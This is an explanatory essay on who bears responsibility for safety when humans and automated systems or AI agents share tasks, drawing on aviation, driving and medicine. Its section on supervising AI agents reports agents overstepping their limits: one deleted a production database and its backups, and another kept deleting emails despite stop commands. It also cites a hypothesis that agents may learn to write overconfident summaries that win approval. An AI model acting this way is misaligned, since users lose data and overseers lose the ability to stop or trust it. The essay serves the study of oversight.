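# Who is responsible for safety when humans and AI agents share a task: human-centred automation and shared responsibility

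## The two positions and the meanings of responsibility

Human-centred automation is the doctrine that machines working alongside people should be designed to assist a human who stays in command and bears ultimate responsibility for safety. Critics reply that a machine may now have information about the situation as good as the person's, and that designers should divide safety duties between the two according to their strengths and weaknesses. The disagreement matters in practice for safety-critical tasks, in which failure can injure or kill people or seriously damage the environment. Examples include driving, flying an airliner and navigating a cargo ship.

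Suppose a driver is looking away when the car ahead brakes hard. The car's computer detects that the gap is closing and that the driver is not braking. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, ask whether the computer may apply the brakes itself or may only warn the driver. This question is about who should act. If the cars collide, people will also ask who is responsible. The two questions have the same answer if whoever is responsible for safety must also be the one who decides. Whether that is so depends on what "responsible" means and on what the driver could have done in the time available.

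### What there is to know, and who knows it

Automation is the use of a machine to do work that a person would otherwise do, such as cruise control holding a car at a set speed. An AI agent also assesses a situation, chooses an action and carries it out without a human directing each step. An emergency braking system in which the computer determines when to brake is an AI agent in this sense, though a very narrow one.

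Both the driver and the computer try to determine the world state, the facts about the surroundings, the equipment and the other actors that bear on what should be done now. For the braking case, Inagaki and Sheridan reduce this state to whether the traffic is unsafe (U) or safe (S) and whether the driver is taking action (A) or not (NA). The opening case is (U, NA). The computer has no direct access to the state, only a judgment about it, which Inagaki and Sheridan write in quotation marks, so "U" means that the computer judges the traffic unsafe. This judgment can be wrong, and they later use P("U"|S), the probability that the computer judges safe traffic to be unsafe, among other quantities, to calculate whether a warning or automatic braking serves the driver better.

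The usual term for the human side is situation awareness, which Inagaki and Sheridan divide into three levels, following Mica Endsley. Level 1 is perceiving the critical facts. Someone who misses them, for example through distraction, may not notice that any action is needed. Level 2 is understanding what the facts mean for one's goal. Someone who misjudges them may choose an unsuitable action. Level 3 is foreseeing what will happen in the near future. Someone who fails to do this may take the right action at the wrong time. The driver in the opening case failed at level 1, so the other two levels do not apply.

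Awareness is different from ability, which is what an actor can do in the time and with the information available. A driver may understand the situation completely but have too little time left to brake. Ability is also different from authority, which is what an actor is permitted to decide or do. An actor has final authority when its decision prevails in a conflict. The distracted driver keeps full authority over the brake pedal but is unable to use it well while distracted. The computer may be able to brake in time, but its designers and the law determine whether it is allowed to.

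### Four senses of "responsible"

In a 1967 essay, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the meanings of "responsibility". *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (Gardner, 2008) recounts that in much of the earlier argument, writers had misunderstood one another because they switched between meanings without noticing. A group of computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York has adapted Hart's list to AI. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sets out the meanings and their conditions, and *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2023) applies them to safety-critical systems.

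| Sense | What it means | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | The actor is a cause of the event | The actor's conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions sufficient for the event |
| Role | Tasks, moral duties or legal duties attach to the actor's position | The assignment should be clear, suited to the context, achievable, and free of conflict with the actor's other duties |
| Legal | The actor is liable to punishment or must pay compensation | For most crimes, the prohibited conduct and a guilty state of mind; for negligence, a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope |
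| Moral | The event is the actor's own doing, and others may rightly blame the actor for it | The actor caused the event, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result; for blame, the actor also fell short of a moral duty or standard of care |

Hart's own list also included capacity-responsibility, which means having the understanding, reasoning and self-control that make a person fit to be held responsible at all. Porter and colleagues leave it out because they assume that people have it. That assumption is convenient when assigning responsibility among drivers and engineers, but whether a machine has this capacity is in dispute.

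Now suppose that the manufacturer built the computer only to warn, that the warning sounds late, and that the cars collide. The causes include the hard braking ahead, the driver's inattention and the late warning. A wet road could be another, since a cause in this sense doesn't need a mind. Each party also had a role: the driver had the task of watching the road and braking, the computer had the task of monitoring and warning, and the manufacturer had to design and test the system. On Porter and colleagues' account, the computer's role consists only of tasks. It can have no legal duty, because no legal system treats it as a person, and no moral duty, because it cannot choose to act differently. On this account, the computer therefore cannot be liable or to blame for the collision, even though it was one of the causes and had a task to perform.

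The driver's responsibility also depends on what the driver was doing. A driver who was reading a message may be responsible in all four senses. If the driver was checking a mirror, as careful drivers do, the driver is still a cause of the collision and still had the task of braking, but blame is much harder to justify. Causal responsibility is necessary but not sufficient for moral responsibility. Legal liability does not always require it. Ryan and colleagues note that someone can be vicariously liable without having contributed to the harm, as an employer may be for an employee's wrong.

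Causal responsibility for a crash can be spread much more widely than criminal liability. In 2018 a test car from Uber's automated-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software kept changing its classification of her and lost the record of her path with each change, so it could not predict where she was going. The safety driver, whose task was to intervene, was distracted. Drawing on the accident report, Ryan and colleagues list many causal contributions, including a deactivated automatic braking system and the company's limited monitoring of its driver's attention. Only the safety driver bore criminal liability, pleading guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors said that the company was not criminally liable, and it settled the family's civil claim out of court.

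Legal and moral responsibility together can be called answerability, which means being the one who is blamed, punished or made to pay. Gardner, following the philosopher J. R. Lucas, thinks Hart gave answerability too much weight. We often ask who is responsible because we want someone to explain why a thing was done. For Gardner, the basic kind of responsibility is the ability to give such an explanation by offering a justification or an excuse. This applies to safety work, where investigators need the explanation whether or not anyone deserves a penalty.

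### Matching ability, authority and responsibility

Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for checking whether a division of work between human and machine makes sense, and Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, extend it to AI agents. An actor's authority should not exceed its ability, and its responsibility should not exceed its authority:

ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

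The rule applies to each part of a task separately, and it primarily limits responsibility assigned beforehand. Giving someone authority without ability is dangerous because they may make a decision they cannot carry out. It is also unfair to hold someone responsible for something they had no authority to influence. The rule does allow an actor to have more ability than authority.

An emergency brake of limited scope can satisfy the rule. The driver steers, watches the road and does the ordinary braking. The computer may brake only when it detects that a collision is near and that the driver has not reacted, and engineers have shown that it can detect this and stop the car. The manufacturer is responsible for the brake's performance, and the driver for the rest of the driving. The rule is satisfied only while the detection is good. A computer that often detects danger on a safe road has more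 authority than its ability warrants, and its needless braking may cause the driver behind to hit the car.

Responsibility and ability are mismatched in a car that can complete whole trips by itself but whose driver must supervise it and take over at any moment. The driver has a wheel, pedals and final authority. Yet Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that a driver with little to do may lose track of the situation and, in time, lose skill as well. If the car raises the alarm only at the last second, the driver loses what ability remains. The driver's responsibility still matches their authority, but both now exceed their ability. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that final authority is therefore not enough to let people act on their responsibility. Porter and colleagues reach the same conclusion by examining roles, and give instantaneous takeover of an automated vehicle as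 an example of a duty that nobody can realistically perform.

The opening case, in which the computer only warns the driver, is less obvious. The computer meets the rule because it has ability to spare, but the rule fails for the driver while the driver is distracted. A warning fixes this, but only if it leaves enough time to look up, understand and brake.

The rule does not determine whether to fix a mismatch by raising the person's ability, moving authority to the machine, or reducing what the person is responsible for. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues regard responsibility as a quality that only humans have, so when a machine exercises authority, the matching responsibility must lie with engineers, designers, operators, users or managers. Others disagree, and this is one of the points on which the positions differ.

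### Three positions

**The human keeps final authority and ultimate responsibility.** Charles Billings set out this position, called human-centred automation, as a list of principles for aircraft. Its central argument is that a person who must answer for safety must be able to overrule the machine. The consistency rule, that responsibility should not exceed authority, supports this. The position is also attractive in practice because at every moment some identifiable person has both a reason to prevent harm and the power to try.

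Current regulation still reflects this position. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships under which the master retains overall responsibility at all times, even when ashore, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026). The code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet mandatory. Several masters may serve during one voyage, though only one at a time. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, the legal scholar Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz explains that the master should have means to intervene, and that remote operators should have enough time and information to understand what the system is doing and override it. He uses the term "capability gap" for cases where the means fall short of the responsibility.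 A defender of human command can fully accept that criticism and respond by improving the human's ability to intervene, with better displays, earlier alerts and an override that works.

**Under shared responsibility, the machine holds some duties and authority, while people and organisations remain answerable.** Supporters accept that the person in charge must have authority to match that responsibility, but they deny that one person must be in charge of everything. When the human cannot act in time and the machine can, they would rather let the machine decide than insist on a duty the human will fail to perform. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that letting the machine take over on its own judgment may be essential for safety, even for designers who otherwise follow human-centred automation. Dividing responsibility is not new. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that car makers already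 answer for a car's technical safety, drivers for the driving, mechanics for maintenance and public authorities for the roads.

British law now explicitly distinguishes driver assistance from self-driving. With driver assistance, the driver remains responsible at all times. With an authorised self-driving system, an organisation called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the way the vehicle drives, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024). The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who need not watch the road and has immunity from offences that arise from the driving. That person still has duties such as insuring the car, securing the load, seeing that children wear seatbelts, and staying awake, fit to drive and ready to take over if the system requests it. Before authorising a vehicle, the government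 must determine that it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a United Nations forum approved in June 2026, are similar. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the system handles all driving tasks and that the manufacturer must demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

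**The machine itself bears responsibility.** On this view, a machine could have responsibility as well as tasks. The philosopher Christian List argued in 2021 that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or some arrangement transfers the liability, or both. He compares these systems to group agents such as companies, which we hold responsible although they are not human. Porter and colleagues also count companies as moral agents, but only because a company's agency comes down to that of its members, who could have chosen otherwise. List's comparison therefore depends on the assumption that responsibility can belong to an organised system itself.

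Part of the motive is practical. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an imagined AI agent that trades shares from bank accounts it controls, and raises the question of what happens if it causes harm and has no identifiable human owner. There would then be no one to hold answerable. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) more modestly proposes machines that give accounts of their conduct, demand accounts from others and use the exchange to improve, which is closer to Gardner's basic responsibility than to punishment. It is harder to say whether a machine could ever deserve blame. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that even a machine with free will would also need a capacity for moral thought, and leaves open that some may eventually qualify. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that no such capacity would be decisive, because responsibility depends on having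 a standing within the human practice of holding one another to commitments.

### Disputes about design and disputes about blame

Questions of design include whether the computer may brake, how early it must warn, whether the driver can override it and how long a handover should take. Someone has to settle these before any accident, using evidence about ability, such as how often the computer misreads the road and how fast drivers respond. Questions of blame include who should pay, who should face prosecution and who deserves reproach. Ability matters to blame too, but it is one of several conditions, and measurement alone cannot establish the others.

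Supporters of human command and supporters of shared responsibility disagree mostly about design. They can agree that no machine is answerable for anything and still disagree about whether a car should be allowed to brake without a human command. Someone who thinks machines bear responsibility may approve the same car design as a supporter of shared responsibility and disagree only about who or what should answer for a collision.

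Using one word for both meanings causes confusion. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes handing a task to an AI agent as a process that includes transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. Tasks and authority can pass to a machine. But if the paper means moral accountability, Porter and colleagues would call the transfer illegitimate, and they warn that such language lets companies shift their own accountability onto the machine.

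Some rules belong to both kinds of dispute. The British immunity for users-in-charge is a rule about blame, but it also means that people may stop watching the road, so the car must be good enough for them to do so. The same law makes it an offence to market driver assistance as self-driving because, according to the Department for Transport, a driver who believes the claim may stop paying attention when that is unsafe.

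## Checking whether the human can carry final responsibility

If responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability, then it is reasonable to make a person finally responsible for safety only where they can ensure it. Defenders of human command accept this, and one of them, Billings, worked out in detail what it requires of a machine. *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (Billings, 1991), written at NASA, gives guidelines for the designers, buyers and pilots of automated airliners. By then, two-person crews had replaced three-person crews, and investigators had traced several accidents to pilots misunderstanding their automation.

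### Billings's axiom and the principles derived from it

Billings assumes that the human operator will continue to bear the ultimate responsibility for the safety of a flight, and calls this axiomatic in civil aviation. The support for it is legal. US regulations give the pilot in command almost unlimited authority, so that the pilot can meet the responsibility. From this axiom Billings derives seven principles:

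1. The human operator must be in command.
2. To command effectively, the human must be involved, which means having an active role, whether in flying the aircraft or in managing the people and machines that fly it.
3. To be involved, the human must be informed about the progress of the flight and about the automation itself.
4. The human must be able to monitor the automated systems, because they can fail.
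5. The automated systems must be predictable, since a pilot recognises a failure by its difference from normal behaviour.
6. The automated systems must also monitor the human, because people make mistakes too.
7. Each must know what the other intends, because nobody can check an action without knowing its purpose.

Billings starts from the pilot's responsibility and derives what designers must provide, and the reasoning also works in reverse. If a design leaves the pilot uninvolved or uninformed, the pilot cannot command effectively, and the assumption that the pilot can carry ultimate responsibility fails for that design. The principles are therefore useful even to someone who rejects the axiom or is undecided about it.

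Billings would keep final responsibility with a human because people are good at detecting signals in noise, can reason under uncertainty, and can form abstractions and organise ideas. These abilities matter because aircraft and weather do things that no designer foresaw. One of Billings's examples is the United Airlines DC-10 whose engine failed catastrophically over Iowa in 1989, destroying the hydraulic systems that move the control surfaces. The crew steered to Sioux City by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines, and more than half of those on board survived. Billings thought that computers, by contrast, could respond to new situations only in narrow, well-understood domains. That comparison was with the computers of 1991, so anyone who relies on it today has to repeat it with the machine they propose to use.

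Billings was less hostile to machines than the word "axiom" suggests. He held that a pilot and an automated system work well together to the degree that the combination uses the strengths of both and compensates for their weaknesses. Supporters of shared responsibility say nearly the same thing. Billings also accepted that designers must automate tasks that are too fast for people, and that pilots may not see well enough to land safely without automation in the worst visibility. He excluded fully autonomous machines by definition, because humans have no critical role in them once they are built. This keeps the subject manageable, but it means we cannot use the doctrine to judge whether such a machine would be safer than a supervised one.

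Automation that bypasses people weakens their ability to recover from its failures, so Billings wanted the aviation community to consider no other view until designers had proved conclusively that such failures would not occur. Few designers could meet that standard for any machine. We can also ask for evidence on whether the human can carry final responsibility, and there is now a good deal of it.

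### Four checks

The principles reduce to whether the person is involved and whether they are informed. Predictability, monitoring and knowledge of intent mostly keep the person informed, and having the machine monitor the human partly serves to detect when they have stopped being involved. The list omits time and skill, though Billings discusses both elsewhere in the guidelines. Both matter because an involved and informed person still cannot command if the emergency is over before they can act, or if they no longer know how to do the job.

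| Check | Question to ask about the design | Sign that the check has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Involved | Does the person have real work to do throughout, or only something to watch? | Long uneventful watching; approvals given without reading |
| Informed | Does the person know what the machine can do, what it is doing now and what it will do next? | The person cannot explain why the machine has just acted |
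| In time | Can even a slow operator notice, understand and act before harm occurs? | The design relies on an average or untested reaction time |
| Skilled | Could the person do the task well today without the machine? | Nobody has practised or measured unaided performance recently |

### Involved: the trouble with watching

Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the control rooms of industrial plants, raised the classic objection to having people supervise machines before Billings wrote his guidelines. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) observed that a designer who regards operators as unreliable tries to eliminate them, but still leaves them the tasks the designer could not automate. These tasks are usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

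Bainbridge argued that it is humanly impossible to monitor for rare abnormal events, because even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. The evidence came from the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who began this research in the 1940s to find out why radar operators missed targets. He asked people to spend two hours watching a pointer that moved round a dial in small equal steps, and to respond whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16 per cent of the double steps in the first half hour and about 26 per cent in the second, after which the figure rose only slightly. "Impossible" is therefore too strong if it means that people notice nothing, but a monitor who misses one event in four is a poor final safeguard for a safety-critical task.

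An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Plants have required operators to keep a written log to keep them attentive, but Bainbridge remarks that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator also cannot check in real time that a computer is making the right decisions if it decides faster, and takes more into account, than a person can. At best, the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If the plant installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, it is unclear whose judgment should count when the two differ.

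Billings cites two takeoff accidents, involving a Northwest aircraft at Detroit and a Delta aircraft at Dallas. In both, the crew apparently did not check the aircraft's configuration as their procedures required, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission did not work. Airlines had introduced such warnings as a backup, but the warnings worked dependably for years and pilots came to treat them as the first line of defence. The sixth principle, that machines should monitor people, can therefore undermine the second if people come to rely on the monitoring.

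Warnings do not reliably restore involvement either. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe the fatal crash of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. Autopilot drove for 37 minutes of the 41-minute final trip. During those 37 minutes the driver's hands were on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds, despite seven visual and six audible warnings. The car then drove under a lorry that was crossing the road. It had been monitoring the driver, as Billings recommended, and the monitoring did detect the problem.

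Billings's remedy was to give pilots meaningful tasks throughout the flight, and possibly to require their consent before the automation acts. Under "management by consent" the automation waits for the pilot's approval, whereas under "management by exception" it proceeds unless the pilot objects. Billings admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep consent from becoming perfunctory, a problem that has since recurred with AI agents.

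### Informed: the Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after takeoff. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff. The two crashes killed all 346 people on board. On both flights, a system called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) had repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on a single sensor to detect when the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, and that sensor gave false readings on both flights.

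The design broke nearly every principle on Billings's list. Boeing chose not to tell the great majority of MAX pilots that MCAS existed, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A 2014 presentation to one airline had described the system, but Boeing later had references to it removed from documents for airlines. Indonesian investigators found nothing about MCAS in the Lion Air flight manual or crew training, according to PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds*. The Lion Air pilots had to counter a system they had never heard of, which acted more than 20 times in about six minutes. They could not predict it, monitor it or know what it was meant to do.

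The Ethiopian crew's situation was different from the Lion Air crew's. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that after the Lion Air crash, regulators ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's written instructions for countering the system, but did not require formal training. The US National Transportation Safety Board objected when the Ethiopian investigators blamed missing documentation, because Boeing had sent the information to all MAX operators four months before the Ethiopian crash. The American investigators also thought the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following the existing procedures.

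The second crash therefore raises the harder question of whether pilots could use what they had been told. A bulletin gives pilots knowledge to recall, but in an emergency they must also recognise which part applies. The House Committee's report cites the safety board's finding that Boeing had considered MCAS activating without cause, but had never examined how all the alerts that could accompany such a failure would affect a crew. On both flights, the faulty sensor set off a confusing set of warnings. A reviewer applying the "informed" check should therefore ask what the person will know in the first seconds of a failure, while alarms are sounding, and should distrust an answer that refers only to the manual.

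The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft had the same MCAS failure and landed safely. This supports the case for human command, since it shows that people can sometimes save a flight when the automation is badly wrong. But the three crews that faced this failure all responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

### In time: how long people need to regain control

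Boeing had assumed that pilots would react quickly to unwanted MCAS activation. In its simulator a typical reaction took about four seconds, but one of its test pilots took more than ten. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic" because by then the aircraft was going too fast to recover. Boeing recorded this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that the company had told the regulator. The regulator's guidance for flight tests allowed three seconds for a reaction, and an international panel of aviation authorities could find no studies that supported that figure.

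Researchers have studied reaction times much more thoroughly in cars. In a typical experiment, a volunteer sits in a simulated self-driving car. After some minutes the car asks the driver to take over, and the researchers record how long the driver takes and how well they then drive. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Christian Gold and colleagues tested drivers who were busy with a task on a tablet computer when the car warned them of an obstacle either five or seven seconds ahead. Drivers with five seconds decided sooner than those with seven, but generally drove worse afterwards. A fast reaction can therefore reflect too little time rather than ability.

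In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control when there is no emergency. In a simulator, 26 drivers travelled along a motorway at 70 miles per hour and took over at their own pace when prompted. The median time was about 4.6 seconds when they had only been watching the road and about 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. Earlier experiments, most of which tested urgent takeovers, had typically found averages of about three seconds. Individual times ranged from about 2 to almost 26 seconds. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and about 800 metres in 26.

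A driver can also have the wheel without yet being in full control of the car. Natasha Merat and colleagues, in *Transition to manual* (2014), measured how steadily drivers steered after the automation switched off. Steering took around 35 to 40 seconds to become stable, whether the handover came at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road.

Volunteers in these simulator experiments expect something to happen, so they may be more alert than a commuter on a familiar road. But Eriksson and Stanton's slowest drivers had no reason to hurry, and some would surely have been faster in danger. The results don't support a single handover time for every situation, but they do show that an average is the wrong figure to use. If one driver in twenty needs 20 seconds and the car gives ten, the design makes that driver responsible for something they cannot do, however short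 the median time is.

Operators need time to understand what a process plant is doing before they take control. Bainbridge reported that operators who controlled a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to do this. They formed predictions and partial decisions that no display could give them at a glance. Someone who has to take over suddenly must act without these. Bainbridge concluded that failures that develop within seconds require a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge argued, they should not build the plant.

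### Skilled: what happens to ability that nobody uses

The check on skill is the easiest to overlook, because a person can pass it when the machine is introduced and fail it later without anyone noticing. Bainbridge described how this happens with manual control. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while an inexperienced one overcorrects, so the process swings back and forth around the target. This skill decays without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may behave like a beginner. People also take over when something has gone wrong, which is when the task needs more skill than usual.

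Knowledge also decays, and some people never acquire it. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of 1983 were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Billings was more hopeful about pilots because he had seen no evidence that extra practice in manual flying would fail to make up for the loss. But he raised the same question about pilots who had flown only highly automated aircraft.

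*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) has since measured the effect at four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system for spotting polyps during examinations of the bowel. Doctors used the system for only some examinations, and the study compared those done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of six percentage points, about a fifth of the original rate, had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

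The study was observational and did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so other changes, such as a heavier workload or different patients, could explain part of the drop even after statistical adjustment. It also does not show that patients were worse off overall, because the examinations done with AI may have found more. But it did measure what matters for final responsibility, which is how well the person performs without the machine. A hospital that counts on its doctors to catch what the machine misses should measure this regularly, but very few organisations do.

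### Supervising AI agents

Unlike the single-purpose machines in the examples so far, AI agents built on large language models can write and run software, operate other programs and spend money. Their users are rarely trained operators. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that an irony Bainbridge identified applies to these agents: the more an automated system can do, the more the person overseeing it loses the skills and awareness that oversight requires.

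In their account, a working agent produces plans, reasoning, tool choices and results faster than anyone can read them, and occasionally stops to ask for permission. Because the user wants the task finished and most requests are harmless, approval becomes a habit. Experienced software developers also take shortcuts, such as trusting the agent's stated plan as a guide to what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Billings's worry about perfunctory consent therefore applies to anyone who spends an hour approving an agent's requests.

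Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that was absent from the plants Bainbridge described. Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate agents. If a tired user approves a plan because its summary sounds confident, and training treats that approval as success, the next version of the agent may write more confident summaries and give users fewer reasons to stop and think. Supervision then gets worse because the agent has adapted to poor supervision. This inference is reasonable given how such systems learn, but the paper presents the loop as a possibility and does not demonstrate it in a deployed agent. It is a position paper, and some of its evidence on lost skill comes from self-reports and from studies of tasks such as essay writing.

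Wang and colleagues collected 695 real incidents from two public databases and classified them by what went wrong between the person and the system. They also noted whether the person took part in each step ("low autonomy", 453 incidents) or the system worked alone between points of human involvement ("high autonomy", 242 incidents). Two of their twelve categories directly concern final responsibility.

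| Failure | What happened | Incidents | At high autonomy | At low autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No timely intervention | The failure was visible, but nobody had a real chance to stop it before it took effect | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Intervention or handoff failure | Someone tried to stop the system or transfer control to a human, and failed to restore human control | 42 | 17 | 25 |

In one incident of the first kind, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds. In one incident of the second kind, an agent began deleting emails from the inbox of a woman who directed alignment work at Meta. She repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent had deleted more than 200 emails by the time she reached her computer and shut the program down. She was involved, informed, about as skilled as a user can be, and quick to react, but the stop commands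 had no effect.

The table counts only reported incidents, so it does not show that late intervention is nine times as common with autonomous agents. Wang and colleagues decline to draw inferences from the sizes of the categories. When they checked a sample of the records that their search had passed over, about 8 per cent also qualified, so they probably missed more than 200 incidents. Few of the incidents they describe put lives at risk, and many at low autonomy involve chatbots. The incidents do show that both failures occur in real use, and that a person who takes part in every step may still be unable to stop the system. Wang and colleagues attribute this largely to how an organisation sets the system up, including how much the system does between checks and whether anyone can undo the result. The same agent could therefore pass the four checks in one deployment but not in another.

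### One pilot in the cruise

Airlines and manufacturers have proposed that, on long flights, one pilot could rest during the cruise while the other stays at the controls alone. Airliners now keep at least two pilots on duty throughout, and long flights carry extra crew so pilots can take turns resting. The cruise is the quietest part of a flight, the autopilot does nearly all the flying, and the resting pilot would still be on board. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as current practice.

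The study reported in 2025 that, with current cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. Its reasons closely match the checks. A pilot alone for hours may become drowsy or bored, which is a failure of involvement. If that pilot becomes incapacitated, nobody is in command until the other pilot returns, and a pilot who has just woken thinks slowly for some minutes (sleep inertia), which is a failure of time. A lone pilot also has no colleague to catch errors and cannot go to the toilet without leaving the controls unattended. EASA kept the second pilot rather than giving the autopilot more responsibility, and turned its attention to "smart cockpit" technology that might make two-pilot flying safer.

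The regulator applied human-centred automation consistently. It asked whether one human could carry the responsibility, found that this could not be shown, and rejected the design. The finding concerned current cockpits, so a cockpit that could land the aircraft by itself after the pilot was incapacitated would need a new assessment. The human-centred answer can also require a second person. EASA could require a second pilot because airliners already carry one, but a private car has no spare driver.

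### The defenders' reply

Defenders of human command can accept every result above and still deny that it counts against human responsibility. On their view, the 737 MAX crews failed because Boeing hid a system from them and let it depend on one sensor, and drivers lose track of the road because manufacturers give them nothing to do and then call on them without notice. They think the evidence condemns designs that ignored Billings's principles, and that it would be perverse to reward the designers by relieving them of the duty to keep people capable. If a company could respond to every failed check by reducing what the human is responsible for, it would have little reason to invest in displays, training or a working stop button.

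The best-known version of this reply comes from the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that engineers have been misled by levels of automation, scales on which every step towards the machine is a step away from the human. Shneiderman separates the two and draws them as independent axes, human control on one and automation on the other:

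| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Activities people want to master, such as cycling or playing the piano | The goal for most complex tasks: reliable, safe and trustworthy systems |
| **Low human control** | Simple devices such as clocks and mousetraps, but also landmines | Tasks needing rapid action, such as airbags and pacemakers |

A phone camera is an example of the top right of the table. It sets focus and exposure and corrects for a shaking hand, but the user sees the picture before taking it and can touch the screen to focus on something else. Excessive automation and excessive human control are both dangerous. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is MCAS, whose designers believed it could not fail, so they neither described it in the manual nor trained pilots to override it. With excessive human control, people make deadly mistakes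 that a simple interlock would prevent.

Pumps that deliver morphine after surgery show how the idea might work where lives are at stake. A simple pump delivers the drug at a fixed rate, with little automation and little human control. A more automated pump could choose the dose from sensor readings, but sensors do not measure how much pain a patient feels. Another design lets the patient squeeze a trigger to ask for more, while an interlock prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over some hours. Shneiderman's preferred design combines these approaches. The patient asks for a dose, the machine calculates a suitable amount and prevents an overdose, the patient can find out why there is a limit, and a hospital control centre monitors hundreds of pumps.

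This pump is well designed and shows convincingly that more automation need not mean less human control, but it does not show that the human should have the final say. If the patient squeezes the trigger too soon, the pump withholds the dose, which keeps the patient safer. The patient has a lot of control over pain relief but no authority to take a fatal dose. A supporter of shared responsibility could describe this as a division of duties, with the patient judging the pain and the machine enforcing the limit. Shneiderman would object to that description because he denies that computers are teammates, but the two would disagree little about how to build the pump.

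Shneiderman also concedes that airbags, anti-lock brakes and implanted defibrillators belong at the bottom right of the table, because there is no time for a person to intervene. Such devices need extremely careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. He acknowledges that loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant remain hard problems, and calls for objective measures of human control, which did not yet exist. The evidence against human supervision is strongest in these areas. The example of a phone camera doesn't help with them, because a bad photograph harms nobody and the user can take another.

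Mitchell and colleagues take up the questions that Shneiderman leaves open. They too want better design rather than less human oversight, and they propose remedies for developers of AI agents and for the organisations that use them:

- **For involvement:** users record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and the agent presents a completed unit of work for review instead of a stream of small requests.
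- **For attention:** organisations enforce breaks, rotate people between tasks, and plant known errors in the agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them.
- **For skill:** people regularly do the underlying task without AI.
- **For independence:** whoever approves the agent's work should not be someone who benefits from its approval.

Several of these measures have a long history. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand briefly in every shift, and practise on simulators where that was impossible. Rotation and unaided practice address the decline that the Polish study found, although nobody has yet shown how much practice would prevent it. Planted errors are more contentious. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. An organisation that plants errors would have to tell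 its reviewers, and could then at least estimate how many real errors they are likely to miss.

Mitchell and colleagues also doubt that people will simply adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while they are under way. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since tired people do not read explanations and may trust a system more just because it offers one. They admit that users may dislike the remedies, and there is early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely too much on the system.

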